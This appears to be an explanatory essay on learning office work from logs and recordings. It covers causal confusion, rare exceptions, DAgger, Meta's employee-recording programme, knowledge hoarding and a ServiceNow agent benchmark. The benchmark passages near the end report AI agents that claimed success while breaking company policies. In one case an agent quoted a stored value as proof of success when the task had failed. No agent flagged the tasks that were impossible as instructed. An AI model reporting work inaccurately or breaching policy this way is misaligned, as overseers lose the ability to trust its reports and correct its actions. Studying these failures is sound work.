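Some columns in a log predict the recorded action well but are useless or even harmful once an agent has to choose the action itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from recorded images. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly. When it drives on its own, nobody else is braking, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. The second model drives better even though it has less information.

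Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies a person's action for its cause. The company could, with good intentions, add a misleading signal like the brake light to its own records. Suppose its software has a status called "query resolved", which clerks set just before they pay a mismatched invoice. A clone given this status matches the clerks on all 400. Once the agent works alone, nobody sets the status, and it pays none of the exceptions. If the agent can set the status itself, it may learn to do so about a quarter of the time and then pay, even though nobody has made a call. The lamp shop had the same problem with its "received" box.

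The pneumonia records contain a similar clue. Caruana and colleagues' model rated patients as safer when their records had no blood urea result, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The missing result reflects some of the doctor's judgement, but would no longer do so if a hospital tested everyone.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the model's input, for example as a small number in the corner of a video game's screen. Models with this extra information predicted the recorded actions very well, but when they played, they needed many more demonstrations to match models without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the model with the lower prediction error on unseen recordings scored fewer points.

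They also cite an experiment by other researchers with a realistic driving game. A model that could see where its car had just been predicted the recorded driving better than one that could not, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied widely, so that difference is less certain. The experiment does show that a model can predict held-out records better and still drive worse.

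The proposed remedy is to train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. This can be done by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act on different subsets and keeping those that get good results. Both methods require information that isn't in the recordings. A company could use the first fairly cheaply by showing clerks invoices with the status switched on or off at random and asking what they would do.

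Researchers have repeatedly met this problem under different names. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several more cases, including driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It finds that each case has needed its own repair or an expensive expert on call, and calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". In the robot system it analyses, copying an input solves the training problem exactly, so here too more data would not help.

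### Exceptions that never reach the model

So far every exception has been in the log, with its reason missing. Other exceptions may be absent altogether. If a certain exception turns up once in 5,000 invoices, a log of 10,000 should contain two, but by chance it may contain none. The probability of that is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{10000} \approx 0.135$$

or 13.5 per cent. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses the same formula, (1 − *p*)^*m* for a situation of probability *p* and *m* demonstrations, in proving a limit on what a learner can get from demonstrations.

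Missing one rare exception is a modest risk, but a company may have many. If there are 50 kinds, each with a frequency of one in 5,000, together they affect only 1 per cent of invoices, and the log will lack about seven of the kinds. Collecting more data reduces the problem. With about 23,000 invoices, the chance of missing a given kind falls to 1 per cent, provided the business stays the same while the company collects them.

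Analysts may also delete exceptions on purpose. Process mining uses workflow logs to find out how work proceeds, and one of its main products is a diagram of the usual paths through a process. Real logs contain so many odd paths that the diagram can become unreadable, so analysts filter out the rare ones. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) describes removing infrequent activities as the usual practice and names tools that support it, including one with a slider. The assumption is that a handful of occurrences can't show how an activity relates to the others. *Discovering Relaxed Sound Workflow Nets using Integer Linear Programming* (2017) removes "infrequent exceptional behaviour" as part of the method that draws the diagram, because otherwise the diagram allows too much behaviour.

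A filter of this kind could remove the less common response to a mismatched invoice. One rule, described in *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022), keeps a link between two activities only if it occurs often enough. The threshold is the size of the log divided by the number of different activities, multiplied by a fraction that the analyst chooses. If the invoice log has five activities (received, matched, flagged as a mismatch, held and paid) and the analyst chooses one tenth, the threshold is 0.1 × 10,000 / 5, or 200. The rule then keeps the link from "flagged" to "held", which occurs 300 times, and drops the link from "flagged" to "paid", which occurs 100 times.

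If a developer trains a clone only on cases that fit the cleaned diagram, all 300 remaining mismatches end in a hold. The clone learns to hold them with near certainty and matches the filtered log completely. The measured loss of 0.81 bits disappears, and with it the only sign that clerks knew something that was not in the log.

Filtering is sensible when the purpose is a readable diagram, and some rare paths really are typing errors. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* also warns about frequent activities that follow no particular order and so blur the rest of the diagram. Its technique removes them. A telephone call that clerks make whenever a colleague is free could easily be one of these activities, so even a company that had logged its calls might lose them before training began. It would be safer to keep the full log for training and use the filtered one only for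 the diagram.

### Small errors over many steps

The invoices so far need one decision each. Many office tasks need ten or twenty, and each action changes what the agent sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why this matters. Suppose a clone makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations of the kind that the expert met. After an error it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. For a task of *T* steps, the expected number of errors is then at most about

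$$\varepsilon\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The last expression is Ross and Bagnell's bound. With an error rate of 1 per cent and ten steps, a task would average 0.1 errors if they stayed separate, but could reach 0.55 if they compound in this way. Doubling the task to 20 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the second to 2.1.

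In the invoice office, an agent might wrongly hold an invoice that a clerk would have paid. The supplier then sends a reminder and later a second copy with a new number. Clerks who paid such invoices promptly never received second copies, so the log has no examples of them. The second copy looks like a new invoice, and the agent may pay both.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

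1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the clone act and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

The training data now include the clone's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The bound on extra errors falls from *T*²ε to roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the clone itself reaches, and *u* is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a clerk can repair any mistake with a short email, *u* is small and the number of errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a mistake sends money abroad and it can't be recovered, *u* may be so large that the method helps little. DAgger did well when Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting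 recognition, but in none of these tasks does the expert get information by telephone.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth under plain cloning is not inevitable. The number of demonstrations needed may not depend on the task's length if the total reward for the task stays within a fixed range, the model uses the same parameters at every step and training uses the logarithmic loss. But the analysis assumes that some setting of the model's parameters would behave exactly like the expert. Hidden context breaks that assumption because the clerks paid one invoice and held another with an identical record, and a model that sees only the record cannot tell which to pay.

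Experts' mistakes also make it harder to learn from recordings. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who occasionally takes a wrong action at random, and a learner meant to perform as well as the expert would without those mistakes. With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It grows much more slowly if the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in situations the learner itself encounters. This gives companies another reason to keep clerks available after recording ends.

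DAgger adds situations to the log, but not the facts the expert used to decide them, such as what a clerk learns by telephone. Suppose a clerk reviews the agent's mismatched invoices, rings the colleague about each one and enters "pay" or "hold". The new data still have the same two answers for the same record, so the clone still learns 25 per cent.

### When earlier events give the context away

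An agent can sometimes work out the hidden context as it acts. Swamy and colleagues study a simple game with five levers, one of which is right for the whole round. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal that is correct more often than not, so it should be able to find the right lever by trying them.

A clone trained on the expert's recordings often fails at this. It pulls a lever at random and then keeps pulling it, regardless of the signals. In the settings where the method fails, after 2,000 pulls it is right in only one round in five. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In the recordings, a pull was good evidence about which lever was right, because the expert knew. The clone treats its own pulls as the same kind of evidence, even though they are guesses.

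Invoices could produce the same fault. Suppose a supplier bills in four monthly instalments, all with the same mismatch. The clerks rang once and then treated all four alike, so in the log a paid first instalment is always followed by three more payments. A clone that samples has a 25 per cent chance of paying the first. If it does, it then sees that payment in the record and pays the rest, although the chance that anyone agreed to the change is still 25 per cent.

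Learners that practised in the game itself, or asked the expert while practising, matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. An office may also have such signals. For example, if the agent holds an invoice and the supplier replies with a copy of the colleague's written agreement, an agent that has learned from its own cases can correct the mistake. It can't do so after a single payment to a supplier that never writes again.

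*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, separates hidden factors that the expert could see from those that nobody saw. The colleague's answer is of the first kind because the clerk knew it, and a model may be able to infer such factors from the history of a case. A fault that changed the amounts on the clerks' screens without their noticing would be of the second kind. Its effects are misleading noise that a learner should try not to copy.

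In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) study which columns a learner can safely use. They start from a diagram of what influences what, including things the learner cannot see, and give a necessary and sufficient test for whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough to imitate the expert's performance. When a task fails the test, details of the expert's behaviour may still make imitation possible. Matching the expert's results is less demanding than copying every action, and it is enough for some tasks.

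*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested methods based on such diagrams on simulated robots in mazes. In one task the expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that an unseen wind disturbs. Ordinary methods learned to follow the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind had changed. Cloning without the compass reached 88.9 per cent of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2 per cent in one that took about 700, and 30.8 per cent in a task of more than 1,000. Choosing the right columns had removed the confusion, but errors still compounded. Two new methods that also let the learner practise in the maze averaged about 90 per cent.

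These results are encouraging for robots but hard to apply to the invoices. Somebody had to supply the causal diagram, which for office work means knowing that the telephone call exists. The learner also practised in a simulation, where a collision does no harm. In the mazes, the remaining columns contained enough information to find the way. The invoice log contains nothing that could replace the colleague's answer, so the company has to get that answer from outside the log.

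### Recording the call, making it or passing it on

The company has three realistic ways to do this. The table compares them with the clone on the next 10,000 invoices, where any decision that differs from the clerks' counts as an error. The sampling figures are averages, and the failure rates for the two imperfect versions are invented.

| Arrangement | Wrongly paid | Wrongly held | Who rings about the 400 |
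|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the likelier action | 0 | 100 | Nobody |
| Agent samples | 75 | 75 | Nobody |
| Clerks ring and record every answer, and the agent decides | 0 | 0 | Clerks |
| The same, but clerks forget to record 20 of the 100 confirmations | 0 | 20 | Clerks |
| Agent rings and misjudges 5 per cent of the answers | 15 | 5 | Agent |
| Agent refers all 400 to a clerk | 0 | 0 | Clerks |

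Recording the call means adding a field for the colleague's answer. With the field filled in, the clone is no longer uncertain about these invoices, and even with 20 confirmations missing it makes a fifth as many errors as before. But the field doesn't help with the 10,000 invoices already in the log, and it is only useful to the agent if somebody keeps making the calls. A clerk who has called a colleague and typed "yes" has already done nearly all the work, so the agent saves little by paying the invoice. The main benefit comes later, when the company has a record of whom clerks call, what they ask and which answers satisfy them. Clerks could also write down their reasons, which developers can use for training. Some clerks under pressure will fill in the field without calling anyone.

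An agent that calls or writes to the colleague itself gets the answer when it needs it. Yu's analysis supports seeking information this way, though the information there comes from trying an action and seeing the result. Yu constructs a family of tasks in which any learner that only observes must do badly on some, while one well-chosen trial is enough to act perfectly. Because this log doesn't show anyone making a call, the developer of an agent cloned from it has to write the call into the agent's instructions or collect demonstrations that include it.

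*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting demonstrations from people who have been given less information about the task. In its maze experiments, some players saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore, while others saw the whole maze and went straight to the goal. Models trained on the explorers' games did better in new mazes, even though both sets of models could see the whole maze. A test with a real robot that fitted pegs into holes gave a similar result. In the paper's analysis, part of the error on new tasks grows with √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is how much the demonstrator knows about the task beforehand and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting *I* to a quarter therefore reduces that part as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

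For the invoices, the company could have clerks from another department do the demonstrations. The regular clerks may have heard about a price change over lunch and would pay without asking. Newcomers would have to ask, and if they asked by message, the log would contain the question and the answer. The agent would still have to judge the replies. A vague "should be fine" from a colleague who hasn't looked at the invoice may satisfy an agent but not an experienced clerk. In the table, such misjudgements lead to 15 wrong payments, compared with none if the agent held every invoice.

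Referring all 400 mismatches to a clerk is the easiest arrangement to get right. The agent handles 96 per cent of the invoices but saves a smaller share of the time, because mismatches take longer. If a matching invoice takes a clerk one minute and a mismatch takes ten, the agent saves 9,600 of 13,600 minutes, or about 71 per cent. This looks like the best choice for a company starting out. The agent needs no new skill, and if the clerks also record their calls, the company gradually collects what it would need to let the agent ask for itself.

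Referral works here because the mismatch is visible in the record. But the exception that comes up once in 5,000 invoices may match its order, such as a bill for goods that arrived broken. The agent would pay about two of these in every 10,000 invoices without referring them to anyone. A hospital that used the pneumonia model to choose which patients a doctor should see would have had the same problem with its asthmatics, because the model ranked them among the patients who least needed a doctor.

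## Meta's recordings of office work

A company whose records miss steps, as the invoice log missed a telephone call, might decide to record more. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to record how they used their work computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. An ordinary workflow log might reduce ten minutes of computer work to a single row.

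MCI runs only on certain work applications and websites. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers* reports that Meta did not disclose which ones. When employees worried that the software could observe them on Gmail, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, confirmed that Gmail was "an approved context" and said it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

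The stated purpose was to help Meta's models with tasks that an internal memo said they still had trouble with, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and that Meta would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. In a separate memo, Bosworth described a much larger aim, which was to have agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. The agents should also "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. Stone confirmed to Reuters that MCI data would help to train these agents.

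### Two months of recording

At first employees could not opt out. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta made some concessions. Relying on a BBC report, Toohey (2026) writes in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

Meta paused the recording programme on 22 June because of a security failure. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that Meta discovered on 18 June that employees throughout the company could access the recorded data, and that its first attempt to fix the problem failed. The exposed material included transcriptions, conversations between employees, performance data, and one person's tax and medical records, according to HR Brew's *Meta's employee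 tracking AI tool put on hold*. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, adds that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed the programme.

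Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline compiled from the main news reports, says that accounts of this conflict and doesn't choose between them. Meta did intend to train models on the data and collected it for about two months. MCI therefore shows what a large company thought worth recording, but not yet how well a model learns from such a record.

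### One licence renewal

In a constructed example, Priya, a buyer at a company that uses similar software, has to renew the design team's licence for a drawing program. The purchasing guide tells buyers to choose a 36-month licence, which costs the least per year.

Priya opens the renewal form and rings the head of the design team, who says the team will probably merge with another in the spring. She opens the old contract, searches for "terminat" and reads the cancellation clause. She considers signing for 36 months and cancelling early, but the fee is too high. She also considers asking the supplier for an 18-month contract, but its sales manager takes weeks to answer. Priya then opens the dropdown, rests the pointer on "36 months" for a moment, chooses "12 months" and submits the form. She has made an exception because the standard 36 months would have left the company paying for licences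 that nobody needed.

| Part of the task | Status | What the recording holds |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the contract for "terminat" | Captured | Keystrokes |
| Choosing 12 months and submitting the form | Captured | Clicks |
| Comparing the prices | Can be inferred | A snapshot, if one shows the form |
| Reading the cancellation clause | Can be inferred | The search and the time spent on the page |
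| Considering 36 months | Perhaps can be inferred | The pointer's pause |
| Ringing the head of the team | Absent | A few minutes without input |
| Rejecting an 18-month contract | Absent | Nothing |
| Knowing that the sales manager is slow | Absent | Nothing |

How much a developer can infer depends partly on how often the software takes snapshots. If it took one a minute, a menu that stayed open for six seconds would appear in only a tenth of the recordings. A workflow log holds only the option a person chose, but mouse movements can hint at one they rejected. Priya's pointer may have paused because she was considering another option, or for an unrelated reason, such as drinking her coffee.

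The call is missing from the recording because it took place by telephone. If the head of the team had written about the merger in an approved chat program, the recording would probably have included the message. The conversations in Meta's exposed data show that some such exchanges were recorded. A company whose staff settle most things in writing would therefore lose less than one where people phone each other or talk over lunch.

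### When the clicks are enough

Meta has a good case for using recordings for its narrow purpose. Training a model to set a dropdown menu requires records of the screen before the click, the click itself and the screen afterwards, but not Priya's reasons. Recording also works better here than asking people, because few could list the shortcuts they used in the past hour, and many would forget the small corrections they make when a menu jumps back to its first entry.

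A developer can deal with the missing reasons by separating what Priya wanted from how she did it. The developer labels the recording afterwards with the goal that she achieved, "set the period to 12 months", and trains the model to produce her clicks when it is given both the screen and the label. If *o* is the screen, *a* the action and *g* the goal, the model learns

$$\pi(a \mid o, g) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \pi(a \mid o)$$

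The label leaves little to guess. The person who later uses the agent supplies the goal, but somebody still has to know that 12 months is right.

Companies already automate simple office work from recordings. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, describe software that records an employee copying data between forms or generating a report, then builds a program to repeat the routine.

Records can also capture subtler skills if the work itself consists of text. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how more than 5,000 customer-support workers were given an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. A support conversation contains much of what the worker knew about the case, so training on it loses less of that knowledge than training on clicks does. The assistant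 also worked alongside people, who could ignore its bad suggestions.

Bosworth's larger aim requires more than recorded clicks. Suppose an agent is about to choose 36 months and Priya changes it to 12. Her correction marks an exception but, like the answers that DAgger collects, doesn't include the reason, which came from a telephone call. The agent would therefore not learn to ask about a merger.

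### How recording changes the work

Following Bosworth's advice about personal email would move some activity out of the record. The 30-minute pauses that Meta introduced for sensitive tasks could have a larger effect, since private complaints, unusual pay arrangements and legal trouble are often exceptions to routine. If an employee does 1,000 tasks, including 50 exceptions, and pauses the recording for 25 of the exceptions and 19 of the other tasks, exceptions make up 5 per cent of the work but 2.6 per cent of the record. Pauses are still a sensible protection, but developers should not treat the recording as a fair sample.

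The law also affects whose work a company can record. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told Reuters that no federal law in the United States limits the surveillance of workers, and state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. European law would probably forbid a programme like MCI, and Platformer reports that Meta could not use it there. A model trained on the recordings would therefore have no examples of how Meta's European offices handle a local contract or a works council.

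American employees who object to being recorded have few safe ways to refuse. Most can lose their jobs at any time without a stated reason, and OnLabor's *Training your replacement one keystroke at a time* points out that an employer may treat refusal as insubordination. An employee might instead let the software run but make important decisions in the corridor, where it can't record them. The recording would look complete, so the missing decisions would be harder to notice than a missing file.

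Other people may try to look more productive when they are being recorded. Ann Schlotzhauer, a psychologist who studies job insecurity, says in HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with ‘knowledge hiding,’ job insecurity* that people who fear for their jobs often work longer hours to look like perfect employees, usually without getting more done. A model that imitated them might learn habits that make them look busy but accomplish little.

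Recording could also improve the record by prompting staff to write down more of their reasoning. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. If that pressure led Priya to type "merger likely in spring, so 12 months", the company would have the reasoning it needs. It might equally lead her to leave out anything that could embarrass the head of the design team. The evidence from Meta consists of complaints and a petition, and nobody has measured whether its employees worked differently.

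### Who is hoarding expertise

In 2026, several articles reported that workers were deliberately withholding what they knew. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* says in the rest of its title that these workers fear being replaced by AI agents that their employers want them to train. The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by Adaptavist, a consultancy that helps companies introduce new technology.

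Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, according to ACS's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*. TechRadar's *Workers are ‘gatekeeping’ skills to protect their jobs* reports that 35 per cent said they were guarding their skills to protect their jobs from AI, and 38 per cent were reluctant to train colleagues in their own areas of strength. Adaptavist published the report in October 2025, six months before Meta announced MCI. The findings are about fear of AI and sharing with colleagues, so they don't show that a third of workers are training an agent or hiding anything from one. The answers are also self-reported, and the 35 per cent could include both people who keep one trick private and people who document nothing.

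Experiments provide better evidence. Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only a randomly chosen group heard that employers can train such systems on records of their staff. That group was more inclined to refuse extra monitoring and to leave its work undocumented. The effect was sometimes small. Among people who kept useful work information in private messages or their own AI chats, those who had heard about the AI training were about 6 per cent less willing to share it.

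A later version of the study offered 971 participants $10 to let researchers use their past survey answers. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41 per cent of those told about AI training refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Many people earn extra income on Prolific, so an AI that answered surveys could compete with them. However, survey answers are not the judgement of an experienced buyer, and a quarter of the comparison group refused without being told about training.

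Cullen and colleagues also use a two-period model to explain why withholding knowledge can be rational. The employer cannot see how much a worker knows, so it must agree a wage before learning what the worker will contribute. Records from the first period train an AI system, which lets the firm produce something in the second period even if the worker leaves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker who holds nothing back produces 100 in each period, and that the worker and the firm split equally whatever the worker adds. An AI system trained on everything the worker does could produce 60 alone. In the second period the worker then adds only 40 and earns 20. If the worker hides half of this knowledge in the first period, the AI system can produce only 30, and the later wage is 35. But the firm expects this and offers less at the start:

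| | First wage | Second wage | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| AI, and the worker is unaware of it | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| AI, and the worker hides half | 25 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

In the last row, both sides do worse than they would without AI. The firm would gain from promising not to train on its records, if workers believed it. The result depends on how much people can hide. If the worker could hide only a tenth, the firm would still make 122. Tacit knowledge is easy to hide because nobody else can list it, so the problem is probably worst for the knowledge that companies most want to record.

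Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to real office work. They gave each of 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, and two of the tasks were clearly exceptions to routine. Human-resources staff handled a private complaint that an employee did not want filed, and salespeople faced a customer who wanted a larger discount than they had authority to approve. A language model then turned each person's output, written reasoning and conversations into a reusable set of instructions, which the participants could correct. Participants also decided whether to let their organization keep the material for others to use. Those others were human professionals in half the study and AI systems in the other half.

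People agreed less often to share their work when an AI system would use it. Those who agreed to AI use shared their conversations less often than their output or reasoning, partly because the conversations were sensitive and partly because they doubted that AI would understand the context. The study was small and the workplace was imaginary, but if the pattern holds, records may omit the reasons for exceptions. In the discount case, a manager may explain in conversation why this customer can have the larger discount.

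Szulanski's survey of transfers between company units found motivation less important than other barriers, but his participants were teaching colleagues elsewhere in the firm. Meta's employees had a more pressing reason for caution, because the company announced about 8,000 job cuts in the same week as MCI. Shanklin (2026) writes in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that the AI was not good enough, so Meta later dropped a plan to lay off thousands. An employee could reasonably conclude that better recordings would have made those layoffs more likely.

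### Past work and paid experts

In January 2026 OpenAI was looking for work records outside its own offices by asking contractors to upload samples of real work they had done, according to The Next Web. Files written years ago have an advantage over MCI's recordings because the people who wrote them were not shaping them for an AI system. But a finished 12-month contract shows even less of Priya's work than the screen recording does, because it leaves out both the search for the cancellation clause and the pause over the menu. Contractors also choose what to upload, and they may prefer successes to cases that went wrong.

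Many employers already hold suitable records that they made for other reasons. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 per cent of American firms said they used monitoring tools to collect data on workers. Call centres have long recorded conversations to check quality, and AI firms often ask for recordings of the best performers. If a company judges workers by how short their calls are, this selection could exclude useful examples of unusual problems, which take longer to solve.

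Developers also pay experts to produce new material. Token Runner reports that doctors, lawyers and bankers typically earn $20 to $200 an hour for writing tasks and grading a model's answers. Mercor, which arranges such work, says it pays out more than $2 million a day. The experts know what they are selling, and a developer can ask them why an answer is wrong. But they often work on invented cases, without colleagues to call or suppliers who take weeks to reply.

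The investment firm Bridgewater used its own staff instead. Sarah O'Connor's column in The Straits Times, *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), says the firm wanted a model to pick out news and financial documents that might matter to its investors. General-purpose models were right about half the time, and better instructions did not help. Bridgewater then trained a smaller model with its experts' help and data, and accuracy rose to about 85 per cent. The experts did not have to put their intuition into words, because the model could read the same documents and learn from the experts' judgements of them.

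## Office software: what agents miss when rules run in the background

Recording software like Meta's captures what a person clicked and what the screen showed, but many effects of a click never appear on the screen. Large companies run much of their administration on ServiceNow and similar systems, which keep records of staff, equipment, requests and faults in one database. Each company adds its own business rules, small programs that run when a record changes and often change other records. A clerk who has used the system for years may know that issuing one more laptop causes trouble elsewhere, but a new clerk or an agent sees only a success message.

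*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 234 tasks on a ServiceNow trial system filled with mock data. The system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automated sequences that can reach across many tables. The agents are general-purpose language models with no training on recordings of this work, so the results are not direct evidence about imitation training. But the agents normally see a series of actions and success messages, which is roughly what a workflow log contains, so their mistakes suggest how much such a log leaves out about the effects of each action.

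### Five assets and two hidden workflows

In the main example, a company doesn't let anyone receive equipment that requires a higher security clearance than they have. An agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to user X, whose clearance is high enough for both. The agent doesn't know about two workflows. One runs when an asset changes hands, and lowers the recipient's clearance by one level if they now have more than three assets. The other runs when a user's clearance changes, and takes away any of their assets that require a higher clearance than the new one.

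Suppose X has clearance level 3 and already holds asset A, which requires level 3, and assets B and C, which require level 1. Assets D and E both require level 3. These levels are invented for illustration.

| Event | Message to the agent | X's clearance | X's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | A, B, C |
| Agent assigns D | Success | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| Clearance workflow runs | None | 2 | A, B, C, D |
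| Removal workflow runs | None | 2 | B, C |
| Agent assigns E | Success | 2 | B, C, E |

After two success messages, the agent would report that X has all five assets, when X has only three. Asset A is gone, although nobody asked the agent to touch it, and X holds E against company policy. The removal workflow doesn't remove E because X's clearance has not changed again.

An experienced clerk might collect B and C before issuing anything, which keeps X at three assets and leaves the clearance unchanged. The workflow log would show two returns and two assignments, but not how they are connected. A model trained on the log might copy the clerk's habit, but its developer would have no more reason to preserve it than the lamp shop had to preserve its nine o'clock start.

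### Success messages and change logs

Gupta and colleagues set 50 tasks of this kind, with an average of 13 steps. Each came with policies the agent had to follow, for example that nobody should have more than three active incidents (reported faults) at a time, or that flagged articles should stay unpublished. In one condition, the agents saw only the system's response to each action. In the other, they also saw an audit log of the resulting database changes, including those made by the hidden workflows. Each entry gave the table, column, old value and new value. The researchers left out changes to the system's internal settings, but the logs were still long. One update in their examples produced 88 entries in four tables.

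The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed, and the percentage that it completed without breaking a policy:

| Model | Completed, responses only | Without a breach, responses only | Completed, with audit log | Without a breach, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

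Gupta and colleagues report that the audit log raised success by up to seven times. That figure counts only tasks completed without breaking a policy, and for GPT-5.1 it means seven tasks out of 50 instead of one. Completion regardless of breaches rose much less, at best from 32 to 58 per cent, though all four models improved on both measures. With responses only, GPT-5.1 completed 11 tasks but broke a policy in ten of them, so a manager who checked only whether the job was done would have missed these breaches.

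Experts designed the tasks as traps, and all 50 are variations on ten templates, so these percentages don't indicate how often an agent would cause such damage in an ordinary office.

In another 50 tasks, models had to inspect a finished sequence of actions and name both the policy it broke and the action responsible. They were right in 4 to 6 per cent of cases from the responses alone, and in 24 to 42 per cent with the audit log. On sequences with only one breach, three of the four models tested reached 80 per cent with the log and the other reached 70.

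The remaining 134 tasks tested prediction. In half of them, a model read a list of actions and predicted the database changes. Its score was the number of changes it got right, divided by the number of different changes in its prediction and the true list together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{actual}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{actual}|}$$

If an action causes eight changes and a model predicts four, two of them correctly, the score is 20 per cent, because the actual and predicted lists contain ten different changes and share two. GPT-5.1 averaged 18 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 22 per cent. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet mostly predicted too few changes.

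In the other half, models had to do the reverse and work out the actions from the changes. They chose the right tool about 80 per cent of the time, but got the tool and every detail right in only 18 to 28 per cent of cases. In many of these errors, models gave a person's username where the system required an internal code. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that models have no firm understanding of the records behind the names. The errors may be partly a matter of format, which a developer could fix by having the software look up the code.

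### What the audit log did not fix

Even with the log, the best agent completed only 30 per cent of the tasks without a breach, so missing information was only part of the problem. The agents lost track of users and incidents as the changes accumulated. Sometimes a workflow undid a step that an agent had completed, and the agent carried on as if the step were still in place. Agents also rarely tried to reverse a breach.

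Some tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a policy. These are true exceptions, and the right way to handle them is to stop and tell somebody. The instructions asked agents to report such cases, but no model identified one correctly.

Checking the result afterwards is sensible, but an agent can misread what it finds. *OfficePrism* (2026), a more recent test, describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It picked the right account and the right tool, then reported success and quoted the stored value as proof. But it had stored text in a setting that takes a true-or-false value, and the system treats any text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on.

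In other cases a check comes too late. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of a trip that falls through after an agent has booked it. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the non-refundable flight. To avoid this kind of damage, an agent has to know what an action will do before taking it.

### Reading the rules

Unlike the Fogbank impurity, a business rule was once written down. It is missing from the record of a clerk's actions, but it is still in the software. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* that an agent should therefore look up the current rules when it needs them, instead of relying on what it has learned from past records.

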